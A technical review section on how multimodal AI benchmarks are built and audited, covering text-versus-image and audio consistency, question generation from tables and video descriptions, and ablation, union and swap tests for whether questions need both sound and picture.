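Transcribing an image of a question before answering it can lower a stronger model's score. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as images. On GSM8K, the open model InternVL3-8B rose from 42.5% to 87.9% when it transcribed the image first, while GPT-5.2 fell from 96.5% to 68.2%. GPT-5.2 had scored 95.8% on the original text, so its transcripts must have left out or changed something important. *Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) also found mixed results when models were told to transcribe first. GPT-5-mini improved on several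 tests, while a small DeepSeek model lost 13 points on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

Extract-then-answer prompting is therefore better as a diagnostic than as a standard test procedure. If it raises a score, the model could read the material but didn't make good use of it. If it lowers the score, the transcript may have lost something the model had been using. An and colleagues avoid that loss by keeping the original input next to the description.

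### Can the synthetic set stand in for the real one?

In both sets, every model scored lower on images, audio and video than on text, but the results otherwise agree poorly. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that the results match, and that the synthetic set therefore simulates real-world use well.

The drops differ greatly in size, especially on video. From text to video, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 41 points on the synthetic set and 22 on the real one, while GPT-4o mini lost 54 and 9 points, respectively. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can answer a real video question from a single frame, if it finds the right one. In the synthetic videos, it has to assemble the question from more than a hundred frames. These are different skills, and users don't often ask a model to read text one word per second.

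The synthetic set doesn't always exaggerate the gap either. Qwen 72B lost 7 points on the synthetic images but 27 on the real ones, perhaps because clean black text is much easier to read than a blackboard. The order of the models also changes. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o mini by 36.3% to 18.6% on the synthetic videos, but the two were nearly level on the real ones, at 64% and 66%.

The real set is too small to settle the question. A score of 64% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the real questions cover only four subjects, compared with 14 in the synthetic set. A developer can use the synthetic set as a quick check that a model reads text in every form, but it isn't good evidence of how much accuracy a model will lose on real lessons, or of whether extract-then-answer prompting will help.

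### XModBench: sounds and pictures instead of words

OmnixR's synthetic images and recordings are all versions of a written text. XModBench, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, also uses photographs and sound recordings of real things. For example, a barking dog can appear as a photograph, a recording of the bark or the words "dog barking".

The questions cover 17 tasks in five areas: perception, space, time, language and general knowledge. The team took material from existing datasets and the web, and used computer speech where recordings were missing. Models helped filter the questions, and people checked them. Each question has four options, in a different modality from the question itself. These are the scores for all six combinations, in per cent:

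| Question → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual → text | 88.6 | 76.3 | 95.6 |
| Text → visual | 79.8 | 59.6 | 91.8 |
| Audio → text | 71.0 | 62.0 | 92.4 |
| Text → audio | 64.4 | 55.4 | 91.1 |
| Visual → audio | 60.8 | 50.5 | 86.4 |
| Audio → visual | 58.9 | 48.0 | 91.5 |
| Average | 70.6 | 58.6 | 91.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 7 points below people when it had to match a picture or video to a written answer, and 21 points below them when it had to match an audio recording to one. People did almost equally well on both tasks, so the recordings contain the necessary information. The model did worst when neither the question nor the options were in writing.

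Wang and colleagues summarize the differences in "disparity" scores, which are easy to misread because each is the sum of two drops. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score for audio against text is −49. Performance drops 27.8 points when audio options replace written ones and 20.9 points when an audio question replaces a written one, an average of 24 points. The −33 for audio against vision likewise means an average drop of about 16 points, and the −15 for vision against text means about 8.

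Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher when the question was visual and the options were written than when the question was written and the options were visual. (The paper's text states the reverse, but its results table is clear.) Part of the difference may arise because visual options require the model to interpret four pictures instead of one. People also did worse with visual options, but only by 3.8 points.

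The audio gap depends heavily on the type of sound. On the language tasks, where the answer options were always written, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.9% from audio and 91.4% from images or video. On the perception tasks, which include recognizing instruments and natural sounds, it scored 62.3% from audio and 97.6% from images. A benchmark whose only audio is text read aloud, like OmnixR's synthetic set, would miss most of this weakness.

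Giving models both the sound and the picture helped little. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 88.6% with the picture alone to 89.8% with both, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 85.2% to 79.8%. The recording repeated what the picture showed, so redundant evidence can apparently lower a model's score.

XModBench also reports the standard deviation of each model's six scores as a measure of stability, which needs to be read together with accuracy. PandaGPT has the lowest standard deviation, 0.5, because it scored close to the 25% chance level in every combination.

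#### Why the answers differ

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, used XModBench questions to study how these disagreements arise inside three open omni-modal models. They gave each model each question as audio and as an image, with the same answer options, and recorded the model's internal state (a long list of numbers) just before it answered.

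They could read the chosen answer almost perfectly from a small part of this state. When they altered that part for only one modality, the model's answers differed between modalities on 77 to 100% of the questions where they had previously matched. When they altered it in the same way for both modalities, the answers differed on only 5 to 25% of those questions. The first result is unsurprising, since changing only one of two matching answers makes them differ.

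Their other finding is more useful to benchmark designers. The rest of the internal state could be used to predict which questions would get different answers with 64 to 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A constant difference between how the model represents sound and pictures did not explain this result. The inconsistency therefore seems to depend on the particular question, though Cho and Park warn that the result may partly reflect the question's difficulty or ambiguity.

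### How large the gaps are in newer models

At least one leading model now answers questions almost as accurately from images of printed text as from the text itself. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 scored 92.3% on MMLU as text and 90.9% as images. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 81.3% as text and 80.1% as images. The earlier GPT-4o scored 11 points lower on OmnixR's images than on text, although the questions were different.

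Smaller models can still score much lower on questions shown as images than on the same questions given as text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% on GSM8K as text but 30.7% as images. Its average reply fell from 617 characters to 32, so it was evidently skipping the intermediate steps, as Gemini 1.5 Flash had in 2024. Sun and colleagues then trained it on its own correct written solutions, paired with images of the questions. Its image score rose to 92.7%, and training only the language part of the model was enough. The model could already read the images, so its original score was a poor measure of its visual ability.

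The choice of images also matters. Changing the font moved some scores by up to 38 points, and handwriting lowered them the most. On pages from real scientific articles, most models did better with images than with text, and GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% with images and 51.9% with text. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen many such pages in training. A 25-point advantage seems too large for that explanation alone, and the text version may have been harder to use for some other reason. Whatever the cause, a gap measured on white canvases doesn't necessarily apply to documents.

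Other recent studies report the same problem. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found an average drop of 15.2 points when written knowledge questions are shown as images, and 10.5 points on tasks that also include other pictures. *TwinICL* (2026) tested six models on learning a task from examples, and all six did worse when the examples and questions were images. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces individual words in a question with pictures of what they name. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by about 20 with more.

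Speech shows a similar pattern. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that four models did worse on spoken questions than on the same questions in writing. Training can shrink this gap. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), a specially trained Qwen2.5-Omni reached 76.8% on speech and 78.6% on text. The strongest models may no longer need much help with speech, since their scores hardly changed when *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) added a transcript of the spoken request.

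Speech and text are equivalent only if the sound itself doesn't matter. *Geometric Alignment* reports that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with the recording than with text alone on 2,420 questions, some of which depended on the sound, although differences in how the model formatted its answers contributed to the gap. Benchmark designers have to leave out questions that depend on the sound when measuring consistency, but need them to measure listening.

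#### Similar scores, different answers

Most of these studies compare only accuracy. Van Sprang and colleagues compared the answers question by question, with a benchmark called REST. It presents each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. To separate reasoning from reading, they counted only questions that the model could transcribe without a mistake. Their main measure is

consistency = questions with the same answer in all three forms / all questions

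GPT-5-mini had the highest consistency of 15 models, at 90.7%, just ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 90.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the much lower figure of 54.3%. Averaged over REST's four sets of questions, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 94.4% on text and 93.1% on images. This small gap understates the effect of form, because the model's answer changed on about one question in eleven.

A model that always gives the same wrong answer also scores well on this measure. Van Sprang and colleagues therefore report a second one: of the questions a model solved in at least one form, the share it got wrong in at least one other form. This share was 8.7% for GPT-5-mini and 82.3% for the small model Phi-4.

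A model may also change its answer when it gets the same text question twice. Testers should measure how often this happens and subtract it before attributing changed answers to the modality.

A harder version, REST+, adds ten images of each question in different fonts, sizes and colours. No model gave the same answer every time on more than 72.1% of the questions. A lower figure than on the original version is partly inevitable, because a model has more chances to change its answer.

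A converted benchmark also reuses older questions, whose answers models may have memorized. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 88.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.9% on MMLU-Pro as text. A consistency test works best when the model can solve the written version, so high text scores are a problem only if they come from memorized answers. Van Sprang and colleagues avoided memorized answers in one of REST's four sets by using a program to generate systems of equations that no model could have seen before.

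## Generating new questions from tables and video descriptions

A converted question appears in full in every modality, so a model rarely has to combine modalities. Designers who generate new questions can decide in advance which modality each fact goes into. OMHBench does this with tables of numbers. Other benchmarks start from real videos and have language models write the questions from descriptions of the picture and sound.

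### One question from three tables

Kim and colleagues built OMHBench from public data on 23 companies, 18 countries, 20 cities and 24 foods. A program picks ten items of one kind, such as ten companies, and makes three tables about them. Each table has three columns that the other two lack. The designers left out totals, ratios and other derived figures, because a model could use them to calculate a number without the table that contains it.

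One table becomes a written text, another a chart, and a third a spoken dialogue. Language models write the text in a style such as that of a news article or meeting minutes, and plotting software draws the chart. For the dialogue, a language model writes a script for four speakers, and speech software reads it aloud in different voices.

The simplified sample question, about the inventory of the company whose goodwill is 8314, needs only the chart and the text. A full question adds a step in the third modality. It might ask for the payables (money owed to suppliers) of the only company with a larger inventory than the one whose goodwill is 8314. With invented figures, and letters in place of the companies' names, the solution could look like this:

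1. In the chart, the company with goodwill of 8314 is company B.
2. In the text, B has an inventory of 1,200. Only company X has more, with 1,500.
3. In the dialogue, a speaker gives X's payables as 640, which is the answer.

Half of the questions follow this pattern. In the other half, a step can select several companies, and the answer is a sum or an average. The program calculates every answer from the tables. The questions have no answer options, so a model is unlikely to guess a number like 640 correctly.

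The program then changes which table takes which form. Three tables can take three forms in six ways (3 × 2 × 1), and the benchmark includes all six, so its 6,144 questions are 1,024 different questions in six versions each. The facts and the answer stay the same across versions, but the model needs the sources in a different order.

Older benchmarks with text and images often favour using them in one order. In MuMuQA, a set of questions about news, the model always has to go from the image to the text. Kim and colleagues used a model to rewrite questions from MuMuQA and a similar benchmark so that half went the other way, and accuracy fell by up to 18%. The rewriting itself may have caused part of the drop.

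To check that the conversion lost no information, the team tested whether simple factual questions had the same answers in the converted material as in the tables, and had a language model rebuild the tables from that material. Both checks found 100% agreement. Speech recognition software got about 3% of the words in the recordings wrong. If the first two checks used the written scripts, which label each speaker, they don't show that a listener can tell the voices apart.

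### Why speech is harder at the end

These are some of the scores on the half of OMHBench where each step leads to a single item, in per cent:

| Order of steps | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, chart, text | 97.5 | 94.5 | 75.8 |
| Speech, text, chart | 98.4 | 96.9 | 77.0 |
| Chart, speech, text | 75.4 | 66.4 | 46.7 |
| Text, speech, chart | 75.0 | 71.1 | 49.6 |
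| Chart, text, speech | 60.2 | 55.5 | 16.0 |
| Text, chart, speech | 63.5 | 50.8 | 16.0 |
| Average | 78.3 | 72.5 | 46.8 |
| Path Balance Score | 32.2 | 25.0 | 2.3 |

The Path Balance Score measures how often a model can handle every order:

Path Balance Score = questions answered correctly in all six orders / all questions

Gemini 3 Flash solved every question in at least one order, but only 32.2% in all six. That share could not exceed 60.2%, the model's accuracy in its worst order, and would be about 21% if results in the six orders were independent. So some questions are easier than others in every order, but for most questions the result depends on where the speech comes.

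Kim and colleagues conclude that models have trouble carrying information from a text or chart over into speech. They sorted several models' mistakes by the step that failed, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Moving from speech to the other modalities, or between text and chart, caused much less trouble. Three alternative ways of prompting models to work step by step did not consistently improve results.

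The dialogue format suggests another explanation. In the sample instructions for a business meeting, the chair first asks who is in charge of each figure, and a speaker answers, "That is me." The chair then names one company after another, and the speakers read out their numbers in random order without saying what each number is. A listener has to recognize the speaker's voice to know whether a number is the company's cash or its payables.

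Telling the speakers apart hardly matters when speech comes first, because the question already contains a number and the model only has to identify which company was being discussed when someone said it. When speech comes last, the model has the company but must choose among three numbers. A model that recognized every word but couldn't tell the voices apart would be right a third of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did much better than that, so it must often have matched the voices or used the sizes of the numbers to infer which ones belonged together.

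Voice recognition is probably not the whole explanation. Questions with speech in the middle also require it, and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 75% on those. A wrong number in the middle step may still lead to the right company, but a wrong number in the last step is always a wrong answer. Qwen3-Omni's 16.0% is also too low for a model that only confused the voices. Kim and colleagues found that models sometimes reported the spoken evidence as missing, which may account for some of these failures. A version of the dialogue in which speakers name each figure would help separate these causes. Without that test, the drop from 97.5% to 60.2% is strong evidence that the order matters, but weaker evidence that models have a general difficulty with moving into speech.

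Changing the order of the text, chart and recording in the request shifted Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by up to 12.5 points, so Kim and colleagues randomized the order in their main tests.

On the harder half of OMHBench, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 49.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48.8%. Qwen3-Omni, the best open model, reached only 15.0%.

### Writing questions from video descriptions

Tables give the designer full control, but nobody films a table. To generate questions about real videos, a system first needs a written record of what happens in them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniReasoning*, describe such a system, called OmniQA, which works in four steps:

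1. **Describing.** The system divides a video into events. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes separate descriptions of the picture and the sound, with timestamps.
2. **Writing.** Qwen3.8, a model from Alibaba, uses the descriptions to write a question, an answer and the chain of evidence that connects them.
3. **Checking the evidence.** The system checks that the chain and its timestamps are in order. A model tries to reach the answer from the descriptions, and another check compares each piece of evidence with the clip it came from.
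4. **Screening for shortcuts.** The system tries each question with no video, with the sound only, with the picture only and with both. It keeps a question only if the answer is right with both and wrong in the other three cases.

In one question, a couple say that they upload their "top tips" videos on Tuesdays, and a caption gives the dates of their trip to Florida as 14 September to 7 October 2016. The question is how many of these videos will come out during the trip. To get the answer, which is three, the model has to hear the weekday, read the dates and count the Tuesdays between them.

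The resulting benchmark, OmniReasoningBench, has 1,150 questions. 750 are about the video itself, half multiple choice and half open-ended. The other 400 require the model to apply something from the video to new material. For example, after a video about a fishing tournament, the model must use the scoring rules to calculate a new team's total.

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, with 57.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about the same (57.1%). Gemini 3.7 Flash did best on multiple-choice questions with new material (72.0%) and worst on open questions about the video (47.7%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the videos, scored 52.5% overall.

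These scores are surprisingly low, given that a question was kept only if the system answered it correctly with both sound and picture. The screening must have been easier than the final benchmark. Perhaps the screening model used the written descriptions, or got some questions right by luck. If it used descriptions, the shortcut check was also weaker, because a silent video can contain clues, such as subtitles, that its description leaves out.

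#### Two earlier systems

The makers of Daily-Omni and JointAVBench used the same basic method, but people checked the final questions.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Daily-Omni*, cut each clip of 30 or 60 seconds into three parts and had Gemini 2.0 Flash describe the picture and the sound of each part separately. The model was then given the whole clip to make the descriptions consistent, for example by checking whether a person in the first part was the same as one in the third. It also matched each sound with what was visible at that moment. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, wrote the questions, removed unnecessary hints from the wording and replaced weak wrong options. The team discarded about 47% of the questions because both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could answer them from the text alone.

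For *JointAVBench*, Chao, Gao and colleagues (2025) had models write separate descriptions of the speech, tone of voice, sound effects and music in 1,046 short films. The model that wrote the questions received only the descriptions each task required. For a question about where a speaker is standing, it received the picture and the tone of voice from one scene, but not the music or the rest of the film. This helps keep irrelevant material out of the questions. For tasks that were difficult for language models, such as putting events in order, the team used fixed templates instead of free writing.

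| | Daily-Omni | JointAVBench | OmniReasoningBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | Everyday clips of 30 or 60 s | Scenes from short films, average 97 s | Online videos |
| Descriptions | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Separate vision and audio models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Candidate questions | About 7,500 | 9,109 | Not stated |
| Left after automatic checks | About 4,000 | 3,974 | Not stated |
| Final questions | 1,197 | 2,853 | 1,150 |
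| Best score in the original paper | 73.6% (Qwen3-Omni) | 62.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 57.6% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

The first two candidate figures for Daily-Omni are estimates based on the rejection rates that Zhou and colleagues report. Newer models do better on both older benchmarks. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 84.6% on Daily-Omni and 74.1% on JointAVBench.

### Errors in the descriptions

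A question writer that has never seen the video will repeat any mistake in its description. Zhou and colleagues checked how sounds were matched to pictures in 100 videos and judged over 90% of the pairs correct. If 90% of pairs are correct, about one in five questions that depend on two pairs will contain a mistake.

Corrections can also introduce errors. In Daily-Omni, if the sound description mentions a "generic impact sound" and the picture shows a slamming door, a model changes the description to say that a door slammed. This is usually sensible, but if the noise came from something off-screen, the description now names the wrong source. Even when the correction is right, it adds information from the picture to the sound description, so a question based on that description may require identifying a sound that no one could identify by ear.

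Automatic checks don't catch enough of these mistakes. After JointAVBench's checks had removed more than half of the candidates, human reviewers still found wrong answers in 20.4% of the rest. They accepted 52.8% immediately and set aside 26.8% that had correct answers but lower ratings on other criteria, such as difficulty or the need for both modalities. About a quarter of the final benchmark comes from the questions they set aside. The human review was essential, because a benchmark with a fifth of its answers wrong would be of little use. Chao and colleagues nevertheless call their system highly effective, because they could keep 71.8% of the questions that reached the reviewers.

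For Daily-Omni, one annotator reviewed the remaining candidate questions in under 30 hours and accepted about 30% of them. That is at most 27 seconds per question on average, less than the length of a clip. The annotator could check several questions after one viewing, but had little time to replay an unclear sound. Zhou and colleagues present the speed as an advantage. Having a second person review a sample of the questions would have shown whether it also led to mistakes.

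Particular care is needed when the models that write the descriptions are weak. In JointAVBench, models described speakers' tone of voice, yet no model scored above 35.7% at choosing a speaker's emotion from four options. The task may be hard, or some of the official answers may be wrong. Having several people label these clips without seeing the official answers would help settle this.

Lin and colleagues mention human validation for one of their training sets, but they describe only automatic checks for OmniReasoningBench itself. A human editor would probably have rejected one of its questions, which gives a table of three products and asks which has the highest potential sales in Canada, given what the video says about competitors. The speaker in the video says that some competitors do 30% of their business in Canada. The official solution takes 30% of each product's US sales, which puts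 Product X first. But the table already has a column of estimated Canadian sales, and Product Y has the highest figure there. Any other percentage of US sales would also have put Product X first, so a model can reach the official answer without hearing the number.

### Realistic videos, artificial questions

OMHBench's recordings have clear voices and no background noise, and the speakers in the sample script never name the figures they read out. A model that scores well might still be unable to follow a real meeting, where people interrupt each other, correct themselves and point at slides. A low score may also overstate the difficulty of following one, since a colleague would usually name the figure, for example as "payables". The charts are more varied, with ten types, 20 colours and 20 fonts, but they all come from two plotting libraries.

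Questions about real videos avoid artificial sound but can still be artificial themselves. One from OmniReasoningBench asks which US state the host of a cooking video comes from and what colour the tips of his tongs are ("North Carolina; black"). The state is given only in the sound and the colour only in the picture, so the question passes a test for shortcuts. But a model could answer the two parts separately, without connecting what it hears with what it sees. To test joint reasoning, designers should also make the answer to one step determine what to look or listen for in the next, as OMHBench does.

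Questions generated from separate descriptions may not need both sound and picture either. On a test set from another such system, *OmniVideo-100K* (2026), Qwen3-Omni scored 49.7% with sound and picture, 46.1% with sound alone and 47.1% with picture alone.

### Models that help to make their own test

A model may have an advantage on a benchmark that it helped to make. The descriptions contain only what the describing model detected, so the benchmark lacks questions about things that model tends to miss. A filter that keeps only questions a given model can solve also removes questions that another model could have answered. Filters that remove questions a model can solve by a shortcut instead lower that model's score.

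Comparing results with a hand-written benchmark gives a rough check on whether describing the videos gives a model an advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which described the videos for OmniReasoningBench, leads Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 by 10.7 points on that benchmark but by only 4.9 on OmniVideoBench, where people wrote the questions. That would fit such an advantage. But Gemini's lead over Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 is slightly smaller on OmniReasoningBench (7.9 points) than on OmniVideoBench (9.1), so the results don't show a clear bias. A more convincing test would be to have a different company's model describe the same videos and see whether the ranking changes.

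A model can score higher on a benchmark than the model that described its videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash described Daily-Omni's clips but scored 67.8% on the questions, below Qwen3-Omni's 73.6%. Describing a silent ten-second segment is easier than answering a question about a whole clip with sound, so dividing the work lets a model help produce questions that it can't reliably answer itself. Errors in the answer key may also explain part of Gemini's low score.

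#### Training data from the same system

Lin and colleagues also used OmniQA to produce two training sets, with 112,463 and 18,991 examples, and trained Qwen3-Omni on them. The model's overall score on OmniReasoningBench rose from 33.2% to 42.5%. Even if no question appears in both the training data and the test, the model was trained on thousands of questions with the same structure and style as the test questions.

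The results for questions about the video suggest that this familiarity helped. The trained model gained 16.1 points on multiple-choice questions, coming within 4 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 4.2 points on open questions, where it remained 17 points behind Gemini. The trained model may have learned patterns in OmniQA's wrong options or become better at ruling options out.

But the model also improved on human-written benchmarks, from 37.2% to 50.0% on OmniVideoBench and from 37.7% to 44.7% on LVOmniBench. OmniQA's style can't explain those gains, so the model must have learned something more general from the training. For a fair comparison, developers should disclose whether they trained on data from the system that made the test, and readers should give more weight to results on other benchmarks.

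### Choosing a method

| | Written by hand | Converted from older questions | Generated from tables | Generated from video descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High (WorldSense used 80 annotators) | Low with a program, higher if people prepare real material | Low once the program works | Moderate, mainly for models and human review |
| Size | About 1,000 to 3,200 questions | From 100 real clips to 61,320 questions | 6,144, and easy to extend | About 1,200 to 2,900 after filtering |
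| Realism | High | Low for text read aloud, higher for real recordings | Low | Real videos, sometimes contrived questions |
| Control over where the evidence is | Limited by what the recordings contain | High, with the same content in each form | Very high, including the order of steps | Moderate, and dependent on accurate descriptions |
| Contamination | New questions, but often public videos | High risk if the originals are public | Low risk with new figures and no names | New questions, but often public videos and related training data |
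| Renewal | Slow | Fast if new source questions exist | Fast | Fairly fast, but people must review each new set |

A generated benchmark may be no larger than a hand-written one. OmniQA produced more than 100,000 training examples, but a test needs more reliable answers than a training set does, and human review limits how many questions a team can keep.

Mixing methods makes sense when a designer needs both to explain a model's mistakes and to show that they matter in practice. Questions generated from tables can show that a model fails when speech comes last. A few hundred hand-written questions about real meetings can then show whether it has the same problem with natural speech. The designer should report the two scores separately, because an average would mostly reflect how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

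Models can draft large sets of questions about real videos, and people can correct the drafts. Reviewers need time to watch each clip with sound and permission to rewrite questions, not just accept or reject them. If the budget doesn't cover this, a smaller set with a reliable answer key is better.

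## Checking that the questions need every modality

Reviewers who watch a clip with sound can tell whether the official answer is right, but they have a much harder time telling whether a model could have reached it from the video or the audio alone. Benchmark builders therefore also need to test the finished questions with some of the input removed or altered. The three main tests below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

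### Removing one modality

*EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,027 hand-written questions about videos with sound. In a modality ablation, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 56.8% with sound and picture, 30.0% with sound alone and 26.8% with picture alone.

These drops show that the model used both streams somewhere in the test, but not that it combined them on any single question. The two lower scores happen to add up to 56.8%, the score with both streams, so the model could have reached that score by solving one set of questions from audio alone and a completely different set from video alone. This is unlikely, because some right answers would overlap by luck, but average scores can't rule it out.

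The result also depends on which model is tested. On Chen and colleagues' UNO-Bench, Qwen3-Omni scored 22.1% from the audio alone, which is no better than guessing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.3%. If they had tested only Qwen3-Omni, they would have found no sign that any questions could be answered from the audio alone.

A low score when a modality is missing doesn't always mean that the questions need it. Hu and colleagues required models to reply in a fixed format and give the times of their evidence. Under these rules, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B scored 8.5% from silent video, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its replies must have been refusals, formatting errors or systematically wrong choices, so the score is weak evidence about whether the video was enough without sound. The prompt also affects scores. Hu and colleagues told models in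 the text-only runs that they had no video or audio, and GPT-5.1 did worse on image questions when researchers gave it a similar notice.

Muting a video doesn't hide what is said if subtitles show it, so Hu and colleagues excluded videos with built-in subtitles. A benchmark builder who keeps such videos should label them, because running a model on them without sound partly tests its reading.

A variation is to replace a modality with text instead of removing it. MiMo-V2.5 scored 48.7% on EvaOmni with the video and an automatic transcript, 8.1 points less than with the original sound. On UNO-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 6.2 points when written transcripts and descriptions replaced the audio, but Qwen3-Omni lost nothing. If strong models also lose nothing, the questions may require the words in the audio but not the ability to hear them.

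### Counting what either modality solves alone

The *union test* uses the answers to individual questions instead of average scores. Testers run the model with sound only, with picture only and with both. They then count the questions the model solved in at least one of the two restricted runs (the union) and compare that count with the number it solved when given both.

Suppose a model is tested on a benchmark of 100 questions. It solves 30 when given only the audio and 45 when given only the video. Fifteen questions are in both groups, so it can solve 60 with a single modality. Given audio and video together, it solves 75. That is 30 more than with video only, but just 15 more than the 60 it can solve with a single modality. The other 15 points of the gain could come from using the audio for some questions and the video for others, without ever combining the two.

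The 15-point gain is a net figure. The model might still answer all 60 questions correctly and get 15 more right, or it might miss 5 of the 60 and get 20 more right. Builders should report gains and losses separately, because a loss may mean that the second modality interfered with the model's processing of the first.

Guessing puts the joint run at a disadvantage in this comparison. On four-option questions, a model that only guesses has a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²) of being right in at least one of two restricted runs, but only a 25% chance in a single joint run. A small gain over the union is therefore stronger evidence than it appears, and a small loss doesn't prove that the questions are bad. A fairer comparison would also give the model two attempts with the joint input, with the options in a different order each time. Open questions with numerical answers largely avoid the problem.

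A positive result shows that the model benefited from having both streams, but not that every question requires both, because the 60 questions in the invented case are still in the benchmark. Builders can remove those questions or report a separate score for the rest.

### Swapping sound and image

The first two tests show what a model can do when an input is missing, but not which inputs it relies on when it has all of them.

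*Seeing What Should Be Heard* introduces a test of whether a question needs both image and audio. The test starts with two clips that share a question but have different answers. For example, the question might be "Is there a cello sound?", with a cello in only one of the clips. Pairing each clip's image with each clip's recording gives four versions of the question.

For each version, testers calculate a margin, *m*, by subtracting the log-probability that the model gives to "no" from the log-probability it gives to "yes". A positive margin means that the model prefers "yes", and a margin of 3 means that it considers "yes" about 20 times as likely as "no". With the source of the image written first and the source of the audio second, the two effects are

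audio effect = ½ × [(m_AA − m_AB) + (m_BA − m_BB)]

image effect = ½ × [(m_AA − m_BA) + (m_AB − m_BB)]

Each effect is the average change in the margin from swapping one modality while the other stays the same. The *Shortcut Index* is the image's share of the total:

Shortcut Index = |image effect| / (|audio effect| + |image effect|)

For a question about sound, the index should be 0. For a question about the picture, it should be 1. Here is an invented example for the cello question:

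| | Audio from A (cello) | Audio from B (no cello) |
|---|---|---|
| Image from A (cello) | +3 | −1 |
| Image from B (no cello) | +1 | −3 |

The audio effect is ½ × [(3 + 1) + (1 + 3)] = 4, and the image effect is ½ × [(3 − 1) + (−1 + 3)] = 2. The Shortcut Index is therefore 2/6, or 0.33. The model answers all four versions correctly, but a third of the total effect comes from an image that should not matter. With a quieter recording or a clearer picture, the image might decide the answer.

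In the small open models the paper tested, the image affected answers to questions about sound about as much as the sound did. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the average effect was 1.64 for audio and 1.68 for the image. The model's index, averaged over 65 groups of clips that share a question, was 0.48. MiniCPM-o 2.6, from a different developer, had an index of 0.55. Across models and prompts, the index ranged from 0.42 to 0.57.

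The formula alone doesn't seem to explain these values near 0.5. On questions about the picture, three of the models had indices of 0.72 to 0.80, so the test can detect a stronger reliance on one modality. When the researchers randomly reassigned the clips to different questions 1,000 times, both effects centred on zero.

Training one of the models on swapped clips lowered its index from 0.55 to 0.19 and raised its accuracy on unswapped clips from 64.2% to 72.3%. The accuracy gain alone would not have shown that the model had largely stopped using the image to answer questions about sound.

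#### What the swap test requires

Swapping is more informative than removal because a missing image can't contradict a recording. The full grid also shows whether the effect of one modality depends on the other. But the test needs clips that share a question and have different answers. MUSIC-AVQA, a collection of questions about musical performances, supplied most of the clips. Only 387 of its 2,521 groups of clips with a shared question had at least two clips with the answer "yes" and two with "no". In most joint-reasoning benchmarks, each question belongs to a single video, so builders would have to plan pairs from the start.

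Testers also need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Without them, testers can count how often the written answers match the sound when the sound and image disagree. This share was 43.1% for the model that later received the extra training.

A more serious limit of swapping is that it leaves questions that need both modalities without a known answer. For example, if the image and the recording come from different performances, nobody knows whether the cello in the video is always playing. The swapped versions of such questions were therefore left out of the paper's training data.

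Designers who build questions from known facts could get around this. In the earlier example with a beep and a lamp, the right answer is known for all four combinations. If the question is whether the two bits differ, a perfect model might have margins of +2 for both original pairs and −2 for both swapped ones. The audio and image effects are then both zero, and the Shortcut Index is undefined. All of the effect is in the *interaction*, which the paper also reports for its own questions:

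interaction = ½ × (m_AA − m_AB − m_BA + m_BB)

The interaction here is 4. A large interaction with small separate effects would be strong evidence of joint reasoning. The tables behind OMHBench would make it practical to measure, because a program can swap one table and recalculate the answer, but the paper did not test this use. An interaction can also appear because models' margins level off at high values, so it should be reported with accuracy on all four versions.

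### Why audits of WorldSense disagree

Four teams have used restricted inputs or a similar check to audit existing audio-visual benchmarks. All four included WorldSense, whose makers had reviewers reject questions that one modality could answer. The results look contradictory:

| Audit | What it counts | Who or what answered | Result for WorldSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Questions solvable without vision or without audio | Not stated; a sample of 10 to 20% | 77% |
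| Kim and colleagues | Questions solvable without visual or auditory input | Gemini 3 Flash | Roughly 70 to 80%, as for four other benchmarks |
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy with silent video | Qwen3.5-Plus | 57.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | Questions answered correctly in all four runs, for each restricted input | Two models, twice each | 14.4% text, 14.2% audio, 15.7% video |

#### Different definitions

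The 77% covers questions that can be answered from the picture alone or the sound alone. The 57.9% that Lin and colleagues measured covers only the picture, so it leaves out questions that need only the sound. One such question asks which instrument is on the right of the screen. The soundtrack features a guzheng, a Chinese zither, and only one answer option names it.

Hu and colleagues used the strictest rule: for every restricted input, they ran two models twice each and counted a question only if all four answers were right. The three percentages can't be added, because a question that needs no media can appear in all of them. For example, a model that has memorized the swimmer David Popovici's time at an earlier world championship doesn't need the video to pick it from four options.

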